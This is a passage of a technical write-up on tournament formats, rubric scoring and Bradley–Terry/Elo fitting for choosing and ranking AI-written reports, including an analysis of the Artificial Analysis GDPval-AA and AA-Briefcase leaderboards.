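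| 3 | 78 | 29% | 46% | 76% |
| 6 | 150 | 50% | 68% | 92% |
| 10 | 330 | 70% | 85% | 98% |

A shortlist of six includes the best report about two times in three when ρ is 0.5 and about nine times in ten when it is 0.8. A random shortlist of six would include it 30% of the time. The first column uses the correlation that GPT-5 achieved among answers to one question. With the correlation of 0.43 from the market reports, the six highest single scores would include the winner of the full round robin about 62% of the time.

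Losing the best report matters less if a nearly equal one survives. If the quality of 20 reports is normally distributed, the best is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, the second 1.41 and the third 1.13. Choosing the second-best report instead of the best therefore loses about half a standard deviation on average. That difference may be trivial if one system wrote all 20 reports from the same prompt, but large if the pool mixes strong and weak systems.

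Evaluators rarely know ρ. They can estimate it roughly by running the full round robin on a few questions and checking how often its winner would have made the shortlist. This check measures agreement between rubric scores and duels, so it won't reveal an error that both share, such as a preference for long reports.

### Where to make the cut

Three gradings per report may not be the best use of calls. If one grading has a correlation of ρ with quality, and two gradings of the same report have a correlation of r with each other, then the average of k gradings has a correlation of

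ρ × √(k / (1 + (k−1)r)).

When r is 0.7, grading each report three times raises ρ from 0.5 to 0.56. This increases the best report's chance of making a shortlist of six from 68% to about 73%, but requires 40 extra gradings. Extending the shortlist to seven gives the same improvement and requires 36 extra duels, although each duel involves reading two reports. When r is 0.93, three gradings raise ρ to only 0.51, and extending the shortlist is clearly the better use of calls.

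The cut should also fall at a gap between scores. On a 20-item rubric, the reports in fifth to eighth place might all score 80%, and a strict limit of six would eliminate two of them arbitrarily. The evaluator can admit all four or regrade only those four. Regrading will rarely help if grading with the rubric produces almost the same verdicts every time, as it did in *LifeSearch*.

Landesberg tested a similar way of concentrating repeats on close scores. The judge scored each of four answers once. If the leader was less than 10 points ahead, the judge scored only the top two again, up to a limit. On 500 questions, this method chose correctly 51.0% of the time with an average of 7.7 calls per question. Scoring each answer once took four calls and chose correctly 48.4% of the time, while scoring each answer five times took 20 calls and reached 51.4%.

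The evaluator can also add one or two reports at random from the 14 that missed the shortlist, mainly to test the first stage. If these random entrants win nearly half their duels against shortlisted reports over several dozen questions, the rubric scores are a poor guide to which reports are better, and the evaluator needs a longer shortlist or a better rubric. Random entrants will rarely include the best report. If it misses the shortlist a third of the time, adding one random entrant restores it in 1/3 × 1/14 of tournaments, or about 2%.

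A random entrant doesn't have to meet all six shortlisted reports. Wu and colleagues could place most new systems with two opponents per task, and using two opponents here would take 12 duels.

### Knockouts and the luck of the draw

In a knockout, the evaluator draws the reports into pairs and the judge compares each pair. Winners go on to the next round and losers drop out, until one report remains. If a round has an odd number of reports, one goes through without a match. Every match removes one report, so a pool of 20 needs 19 matches, or 114 duels if the judge compares each pair three times in each order.

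In a knockout, one wrong result can eliminate the best report. If that report has an 80% chance of winning each match, it has only a 51% chance (0.8³) of winning all three matches in a knockout of eight. The draw can also distort the places below first. With eight reports and a random draw, the second-best report has a three in seven chance of landing in the same half as the best, in which case it will miss the final even if every verdict is right.

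*Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) used knockouts to improve grades rather than to find a winner. In each match, the judge scored both answers, and the one with the higher score advanced. An answer's final grade was the average of all its scores. The paper tested three Llama models as judges on university exam answers and translations that experts had already graded. The average correlation with the experts' grades was 0.405 when answers were scored alone, 0.441 with the knockout, and 0.475 with a knockout in which each pair was judged in both orders.

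Some of this gain may come from having more scores. A knockout of N answers has N−1 matches, and each match scores both answers, so answers get almost two scores on average, or almost four when each match is judged in both orders. Answers graded alone got one. With the largest judge, the knockout did worse on translations than scoring each one alone, with a correlation of 0.268 using both orders, compared with 0.397. Sandan and colleagues suggest that the judge could already grade this simpler task well, and that the second translation only added noise.

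*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seeds the knockout so that the result depends less on a chance draw. One model writes all eight answers in the pool, one of them without any randomness, and the judge compares each of the other seven with that one. The resulting provisional order is used to pair first with eighth, second with seventh and so on. Seeding takes seven comparisons and the knockout another seven, for a total of 14, half the 28 in a round robin.

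To compare formats, the researchers used each one to train a travel-planning model, rewarding the plans that ranked higher. They then measured how often the trained model's plans beat a set of reference plans. The starting model's plans won 16.4% of the time.

| Format | Comparisons among eight plans | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Every plan against one fixed plan | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss tournament | 12 | 28.3% |
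| Double elimination (out after two losses) | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout came within 0.4 points of the round robin and did better on two of the five kinds of travel task, so the gap is too small to interpret.

Rubric scores could also provide the seeding for a knockout tournament. A good report that scores badly would then face a strong opponent in the first round, whereas a shortlist would exclude it.

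### Swiss tournaments and adaptive pairing

A Swiss tournament keeps every report in until the end. The first round pairs reports at random or by seed, and each later round pairs reports with the same or similar win–loss records. After a fixed number of rounds, usually about log₂ n for n reports, the evaluator ranks the reports by wins or by fitted Bradley–Terry strengths. For 20 reports, the tournament takes five rounds of ten matches.

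| Format for 20 reports | Pairs | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full round robin | 190 | 1,140 |
| Swiss, five rounds | 50 | 300 |
| Three gradings each, then a round robin of six | 15 | 150 |
| One grading each, then a seeded knockout | 19 | 134 |
| Knockout with a random draw | 19 | 114 |

In their tournament of AI counsellors, Chen and colleagues ranked 12 models in four Swiss rounds, with 24 pairings instead of the 66 in a full round robin. As a check, they ran both formats with six of the models. Each model took part in 600 battles in the Swiss tournament and 1,000 in the round robin, and the final Elo ratings did not differ significantly. But 600 battles per model correspond to three rounds, which cover nine of the 15 possible pairs, so the two formats were likely to agree.

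*WATERFALL* (2026) compared formats for choosing among game-playing programs during training. At an early stage, the Swiss tournament had the same winner as the round robin but only two of the same top three. At a later stage, it had all three, with about half the comparisons. A less demanding format, in which candidates met one after another, gave a different result from the round robin both times.

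Swiss pairing mostly matches reports that seem close in quality. These duels are the most informative if the judge is reliable, but judges do worst on close pairs. Chen and colleagues asked two experienced counsellors to judge some of the same battles as an AI judge and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When a strong model faced a weak one, the AI judge's kappa with the counsellors was 0.96 to 1.00. When two strong models faced each other, it was about 0.57, although the counsellors' kappa with each other was still 0.85. Extra rounds among the leaders may therefore mostly measure preferences of the AI judge that human experts don't share.

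Adaptive pairing goes further than matching records by re-estimating strengths after each result and choosing the next opponent from those closest in strength. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to add a new model to an existing ranking, narrowing down its place with each comparison. Placing the new model in a ranking of 20 takes five comparisons instead of 19, and the results were almost identical to those of a full round robin.

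Each of those comparisons covers many questions, so one wrong verdict has little effect. In a tournament of reports on one question, a comparison may include only a few duels. An early mistake could then send a good report towards the bottom of the ranking, where it would meet only weak opponents until later wins brought it back up.

### Repeated tournaments as a training reward

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the *JudgmentBench* team) used knockouts to train a model to write research reports. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B wrote eight reports on each question, and the larger Qwen2.5 72B judged them with a rubric for that question in its prompt. In the simplest version, a program shuffled the reports and paired them, and each winner got one point and a place in the next round. The program could repeat the knockout with a new draw and add up the points, so one unlucky draw mattered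 less. Another version put the reports in groups of four, and two from each group advanced.

The training method, GRPO, makes a model more likely to write reports like those that earned more than the average for their group. The baselines used the same method or close variants of it, but with rewards from single scores or from a full round robin. Yang and colleagues tested the trained models on DeepResearch Bench after one and two passes through the training data:

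| Source of the reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Best method based on single scores | 42.79 | 50.71 |
| Round robin | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Knockouts, average of ten settings | 47.15 | 51.81 |
| Knockouts, best setting | 52.28 | 55.09 |

The untrained model scored 32.13. Yang and colleagues report a gain of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, but 4.52 is the gap between their best setting and the round robin. GDPO, which uses single scores on each rubric item, did slightly better than the round robin, so the gain over the strongest baseline is 4.38 points.

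That figure also comes from the best of ten settings, each trained only once. On average, the ten settings beat the best baseline by about one point. More repeats did not always raise the score. After one pass, the version with pairs scored 52.28 with three repeats but 46.33 with four.

Four repeats of the paired knockout take 28 judge calls per question, the same as the round robin, so this is the fairest comparison. The two scored about the same after one pass, at 46.33 and 46.25, but the knockouts led by 55.04 to 50.57 after two. Each had only one training run, so it isn't clear how much of this lead would recur.

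The gains also appeared when a different model, Qwen3 30B, graded the reports after one pass, so they did not come only from learning one judge's preferences. All four knockout settings in that test beat every baseline, scoring between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for the round robin.

A training reward only has to be right on average over thousands of questions. Neither *Tournament-GRPO* nor *ArenaRL* shows how often the winner of a tournament was the best report in its pool.

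### Winners that depend on the opponents

A short tournament can hide circular preferences. If the judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the report that skips the first round of a three-report knockout always wins. For example, if C sits out, A beats B and then loses to C. A round robin would reveal the circle because each report would have one win and one loss.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues measured how often this happens on single questions, using answers from groups of three chatbots. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 4.0% of questions produced a circle or a similar inconsistency when the three chatbots were far apart in quality, and 8.5% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of the gap in quality. Both judges are old, and GPT-5.5 produced very few circles in *CompareDR*. But the pattern with GPT-4 Turbo suggests that a shortlist of similar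 reports is likely to produce more circles than the whole pool.

Position bias caused some of the circles. For GPT-4 Turbo, judging every pair in both orders reduced inconsistency by 17% to 44% compared with a random order. Some circles remained even on questions where swapping the order never changed a preference. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but led to more circles, and allowing ties increased both.

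Averaging over many questions removes most of the problem. The researchers found no circles in the overall win rates of 20 chatbots, but the rankings still depended on the opponent. When they ranked the chatbots by win rate against one fixed opponent, and repeated this with each of the 20 as the opponent, only 20% kept the same place in every ranking.

A round robin with fitted strengths removes the need to choose a fixed opponent. It also agreed better with a ranking based on human votes, raising the Kendall correlation from 0.821 to 0.863 after a correction for length. For 20 chatbots, that means the round robin ordered 177 of the 190 pairs as people did, compared with 173 for the fixed opponent.

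Even in a round robin, a new entrant can change the order of the others. Suppose a near copy of C joins the circle of A, B and C and gets the same verdicts as C against A and B. B gains a win and A gains a loss, so B moves ahead of A, although A still beats B every time. This can happen when one system contributes several similar reports. Evaluators can limit the effect by admitting only one report from each group of near copies. If the leaders form a circle, evaluators should publish a joint first place or ask a person to choose.

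### Adaptive pairing and apparent reliability

Adaptive pairing can also make results look more reliable than they are. Schools that use comparative judgement often publish a reliability coefficient, which estimates how much of the spread in fitted strengths reflects real differences rather than error. Tom Bramley of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment showed in simulations published in 2015 that adaptive pairing can inflate this coefficient.

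This can happen in a Swiss tournament of eight equally good reports if the judge decides every match by tossing a coin. After three rounds, one report has three wins, three have two, three have one and one has none. On average, the unbeaten report's first-round opponent finishes with one win, its second-round opponent with 1.5 and its third-round opponent with two. Its opponents therefore average 1.5 wins, the same as the whole pool.

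If the pairs had been random, the opponents of an unbeaten report would have averaged only one win, because each had lost to it and won about half of its other two matches. A Bradley–Terry fit would rate those opponents as weak and therefore rate the unbeaten report lower. In the Swiss tournament, the fit doesn't lower its rating in this way. Likewise, the report with no wins is rated lower than it would be with random pairs, because it seems to have lost to ordinary opponents rather than strong ones. The fitted strengths therefore spread further apart, although all eight reports are equally good, and the wider spread looks like higher reliability.

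A safer check uses duels that did not affect the choice of opponents. With 20 reports, the evaluator could draw 30 of the 190 pairs at random, have the judge make new comparisons of each pair in both orders, and count how often the report with the higher fitted strength wins. If the strengths come mostly from luck, they will predict the winner only about half the time, however high the reliability coefficient is.

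## A published ranking that combines rubrics and duels

A public ranking has to add new systems every few weeks while keeping its older numbers meaningful, whereas a tournament among 20 reports on one question ends when the evaluator has a winner. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, maintains two public rankings for professional documents such as spreadsheets, presentations and memos. GDPval-AA uses only duels, and AA-Briefcase combines duels with a rubric.

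### From human experts to a panel of AI judges

GDPval-AA takes its tasks from GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025. GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, and its tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average. One task, described in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, is to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band. Experts compared each model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which, and OpenAI's main measure was the model's win rate. Once models nearly always beat the same opponent, their win rates no longer show which model is better, so OpenAI proposed using stronger models as opponents over time.

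In GDPval-AA, models duel one another on 220 of these tasks, and AI judges replace the experts. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* records several changes of judge. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview decided every duel at first, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later replaced it. In June 2026 the company switched to a panel of three models. Since September the panel has consisted of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and one of them, chosen at random, decides each duel.

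A panel dilutes a judge's bias without removing it. Suppose one judge gives its own company's models 65% of duels between evenly matched reports. If it were the only judge, those models would gain a lead of 108 Elo points. With two impartial judges also on the panel, they would win 55% of the duels and lead by 35 points. Claude Opus 5.5 is first on GDPval-AA, only 9 points ahead of Muse Wonder Full, whose maker, Meta, has no judge on the panel. A Claude judge that gave Anthropic's models 54% of even duels could produce a lead of that size. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Artificial Analysis tested a different panel for such favouritism on legal documents and found very little.

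The company first spreads each model's duels evenly across tasks, judges and opponents. It then mostly pairs models with similar ratings, so the earlier warning about adaptive pairing and apparent reliability applies here.

### Three kinds of judgement in AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks in four long business projects. The models have to find what they need in nearly 2,000 files, which include 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. The judges assess each deliverable in three ways:

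| What they assess | Method |
|---|---|
| Task success: correct evidence, instructions followed, right conclusions | Pass/fail rubric checks on one deliverable |
| Quality of analysis | Duel with another model's deliverable |
| Presentation | Duel with another model's deliverable |

One check in *AA Briefcase Lite*, a public example from Artificial Analysis, concerns the names of housing systems for hens in New Zealand. The deliverable earns credit only if it meets all six of the check's conditions, such as using the official terms "free-range" and "barn".

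Artificial Analysis combined rubrics and duels to catch work that looks polished but is wrong. In the June results, published in *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), Claude Fable 5 led on the rubric and on analysis, while Claude Opus 4.8 shared the lead on presentation. Duels alone would not have shown that Fable 5 passed every check on only 3% of tasks, or that no model passed more than half of the checks on 31 of the 91 tasks.

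Rubric checks and duels each have their own panel of three AI judges, and one judge from the panel gives each verdict. Using one judge per verdict lets the company judge more matches with the same number of calls. The experiment with *CyclicJudge* suggests that dividing the work among judges makes a ranking less dependent on any one of them.

Each rubric check always goes to the same judge. If Gemini is strict about citations, it is equally strict with every model on the checks it handles. If the judge were picked at random each time, a model could fail a check that another passed because its judge was stricter. A judge could still favour its own company's models on the checks it handles.

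### Turning rubric scores into matches

*CompareDR* puts duel results on the same 0–100 scale as its marks and averages the two. AA-Briefcase does the reverse and turns rubric results into synthetic matches. In each match, a program rather than a judge compares the rubric results of two deliverables and records a winner. The company then fits Elo ratings to the matches, as it does for duels.

Artificial Analysis describes this step only as "a deterministic comparison" and mentions no allowance for the margin. It also doesn't specify whether a match covers a whole task or a single check, which can matter a great deal. Suppose models X and Y complete ten tasks:

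| Number of tasks | X's rubric score | Y's rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 90% |
| Average over all ten | 58% | 89.4% |

If each match covers one task and the higher score wins, X wins 60% of the matches and leads by 70 Elo points, even though it wins six tasks by one percentage point each and loses four by 80 percentage points each.

If each match covers one check, the ranking preserves the margin in checks passed. A model wins a match when it passes a check that its opponent fails, and equal verdicts count as half a win for each model. If every task had the same number of checks, X would win 34.3% of these matches and trail Y by 113 points. The same rubric results can therefore put either model first, depending on what each match covers.

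Counting whole tasks prevents a few unusual tasks from dominating the result. Evaluma's *Ranking Models by Head-to-Head Dominance* notes that a model whose average depends on a few exceptional results can have the best average while losing most of its direct comparisons. But a company that needs dependable work would want to know that X failed badly on four tasks out of ten.

Both kinds of match also discard the absolute level of performance, so the rubric pass rates are worth reading separately. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates of 21.4% for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 19.3% for Inkling and 18.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

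The company doesn't publish a weight for each of the three parts. In a joint fit, a part with more matches normally has more influence, and synthetic matches take almost no extra work to create once the judges have graded the deliverables. Readers therefore can't work out how much the rubric contributes to the final rating.

### Allowing for mistaken verdicts

Since September, Artificial Analysis has fitted both rankings with Crowd-BT, a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for unreliable judges. In its standard form, the chance that a judge prefers i to j is

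P(judge prefers i) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p), where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the two strengths, p is the chance that i wins according to those strengths, and η is the quality of the judge. An η of 1 gives the ordinary model, and an η of 0.5 makes the verdicts coin tosses. The company estimates η from past judgements, separately for analysis and presentation.

Suppose η is 0.9. A model with a 90% chance of winning should receive 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, or 82%, of the verdicts. The ordinary model converts 82% into a lead of 263 points, but Crowd-BT treats some of the losses as the judge's errors and gives a lead of 382. The effect is smaller in a close contest, where a model that wins 55% of verdicts leads by 44 points instead of 35. This is consistent with the company's statement that the change moved the ratings but largely preserved the order.

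BT-sigma, the method for weighting judges without human ratings, assumes that even a poor judge will almost always choose correctly when the gap in quality between two reports is large enough, while Crowd-BT leaves every judge some chance of error at any gap. Neither method can detect a preference that all the judges share.

Artificial Analysis makes no such allowance for the synthetic matches, because a program decides them. The program compares the scores without error, but the scores come from AI judges. A deliverable that wins by one check may have won because of a grading mistake, and the fit still treats the result as certain.

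### What a rating means

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 1811 points, Claude Opus 5.5 second with 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 third with 1781, all at their highest effort setting. Sonnet's 30-point lead over Fable implies a 54% chance of winning a match, and its 158-point lead over Claude Opus 5, in 15th place, implies a 71% chance.

These chances are corrected for mistaken verdicts. If η were 0.9, the judges would prefer Sonnet to Opus 5 in about 67% of duels. The rating also combines task success, analysis and presentation, so 71% isn't the chance that a client would prefer Sonnet's document.

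Only score differences within one ranking are meaningful. Artificial Analysis anchors AA-Briefcase by fixing GPT-5.5, at its medium setting, at 1000, and GDPval-AA by fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Fable 5.2 scores 1781 on AA-Briefcase and 1830 on GDPval-AA, but this doesn't mean that it is better at GDPval-AA. Its position relative to a rival is more informative. It leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 109 points on AA-Briefcase and trails it by 26 on GDPval-AA.

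The same caution applies to one ranking at different dates, as GDPval-AA shows:

| Date in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Lead of Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | 1777 | not yet in the pool | |
| 3 June | 1769 | 1890 | 121 |
| 16 June, new version | 1531 | 1638 | 107 |

The April rating comes from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, and the 3 June ratings come from a later version of the same page. GPT-5.5 lost 238 points in the next two weeks, mainly because Artificial Analysis (2026) had redefined the scale to set human performance at 1000. The predicted win rate of Opus against GPT-5.5 fell only from 67% to 65%. This small change has several possible causes, because the company had also introduced the panel of judges and raised the limit on working steps from 100 to 250.

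On the June scale, Opus 4.8 scored 638 points above the human professionals, which implies that AI judges would prefer its work to theirs in 97.5% of duels. This prediction doesn't extend to the experts who judged the original GDPval. The company has since anchored the scale to a DeepSeek model, so a score of 1000 is no longer defined as human performance.

### New models, new judges and frozen ratings

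Adding a strong newcomer can change the gaps between existing models. If the Bradley–Terry model described the verdicts perfectly, this would happen only through random error. Suppose A wins 64% of duels against B, a lead of 100 points. A newcomer then beats A 90% of the time and B 85% of the time, with equal numbers of duels for each pair. Given A's lead, Bradley–Terry predicts that B will lose to the newcomer more often than A does, but B loses less often. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to all three results therefore cuts A's lead over B to about 66 points, although no verdict between A and B has changed.

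In practice, ratings can change only slightly. MiniMax-M3 was rated 1116 when AA-Briefcase launched and 1113 six days later, when Artificial Analysis (2026) published new figures. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the sampling and the anchor of both rankings to make ratings more stable as new models join.

A new judge can cause larger changes, because it may weigh qualities differently. If the old and new verdicts are fitted together, the ratings of long-standing models reflect the old panel's preferences more than newcomers' ratings do. The company replaced its duel judges in September but kept the older rubric judges, so it didn't have to regrade existing deliverables to keep the pass rates comparable.

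AA-Briefcase also makes up 15% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the company's overall score for each model. For the Index, the company freezes a model's rating on entry and converts it with

contribution = (Elo − 500) / 2000,

with limits at 0 and 1. A rating of 1811 becomes 0.656, and each 100 Elo points are worth 0.75 points on the 100-point Index.

Freezing a model's rating when it enters keeps its Index score from changing whenever a rival appears, but it also preserves any error in that initial rating. Suppose a model enters at 1700 and later drifts to 1690 on the live leaderboard, and a newcomer then enters at 1695. The newcomer is ahead on the leaderboard but behind in the Index, which still uses 1700 for the older model.

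### How precise the ratings are

Both leaderboards publish 95% confidence intervals. On GDPval-AA, the top three models score 1866, 1857 and 1856, with intervals of 25 to 27 points either side, which are too wide to tell the models apart. On AA-Briefcase, the intervals are only about 10 points either side, and those of Sonnet 5.5 in first place and Fable 5.2 in third don't overlap.

The AA-Briefcase intervals look surprisingly narrow for 91 tasks. Between evenly matched models, an interval of ±10 points requires about 4,600 independent duels. Each model submits only one deliverable per task, which means that many verdicts are about the same deliverable. By the formula for correlated verdicts, 91 tasks can be equivalent to 4,600 independent duels only if the correlation between verdicts on the same deliverable is below 0.02.

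For synthetic matches it may be much higher. If equally strong models meet task by task and never tie, a model's results against two opponents on the same task have a correlation of one third, because both depend on the model's same rubric score. Its 91 deliverables then give no more information than 273 independent matches, however many opponents it meets, and the interval is about 41 points either side. The duels on analysis and presentation would narrow the interval, but they concern the same 91 deliverables.

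The published intervals could still fairly estimate how much the ratings would change if the company drew different matches between the same deliverables. They are best read as a minimum for the uncertainty about how the models would do on new tasks. The GDPval-AA intervals are less of a problem, because reaching 25 points takes about 740 independent duels, and 220 tasks can supply the equivalent of that many if duels on the same task have a correlation of up to 0.30.

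### Turning duels into a checklist

PrefNugget combines the methods in the opposite direction. It uses duels to write a checklist, then grades each report alone. *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, by Dietz and Yang, applied it to reports that research teams had submitted to the 2025 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where the US standards institute NIST evaluates search systems.

An AI judge compares each report with four others on the same topic and picks the better one or declares a tie. For each pair with a winner, a language model writes up to two factual questions that the winner answers much better than the loser, reusing questions from earlier pairs where possible. The process stops after 20 different questions or 100 pairs. Finally, the model grades how well each report answers each question, from 0 to 5.

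*JudgmentBench* suggested looking for criteria that reflect what experts choose. PrefNugget does something similar with an AI judge's choices. Once the checklist exists, grading a new report takes 20 questions and no duels, and the grades show which questions the report answered badly.

Dietz and Yang tried three ways of calculating a score. The official ranking combined coverage of questions that human assessors had selected with a check on whether citations supported the text. The table shows how well each method reproduced it:

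| Method | Kendall correlation | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' automatic method | 0.636 | 82% |
| Accuracy of citations alone | 0.559 | 78% |
| PrefNugget, highest grade on any question | 0.390 | 70% |
| PrefNugget, share of questions graded 4 or 5 | 0.360 | 68% |
| PrefNugget, average grade | 0.355 | 68% |
| Length alone | 0.222 | 61% |

PrefNugget matched the official ranking better than report length did, but much worse than a measure of citations alone. Citations count heavily in the official ranking and PrefNugget doesn't check them, so some of the disagreement reflects a difference in aims. The organisers' method also had an advantage, because the official scores came from a version of the same software.

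The most successful variant used only each report's grade on the question it answered best, so its success is weak evidence for the checklist as a whole. Dietz and Yang also found after submitting their results that allowing ties in the duels had slightly reduced performance.

The experiment didn't compare this checklist with one written without duels, but a related test did, using checklists to guide the writing of new reports. Reports that followed PrefNugget's questions scored 0.480 on the official measure, while reports that followed questions the language model wrote from its own knowledge scored 0.522. The duels brought no visible benefit in that test, although a checklist that helps with writing isn't necessarily good for grading.

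A checklist built from duels also misses requirements that none of the reports meet. If all the bus reports leave out the cost of charging equipment, no winner covers it better than a loser, so a question about it never enters the checklist. The experts who wrote the AA-Briefcase rubric could include such requirements. Dietz and Yang warn of a further risk when the same kind of model writes the reports, creates the questions and grades the answers, and advise evaluators to keep human assessors involved.
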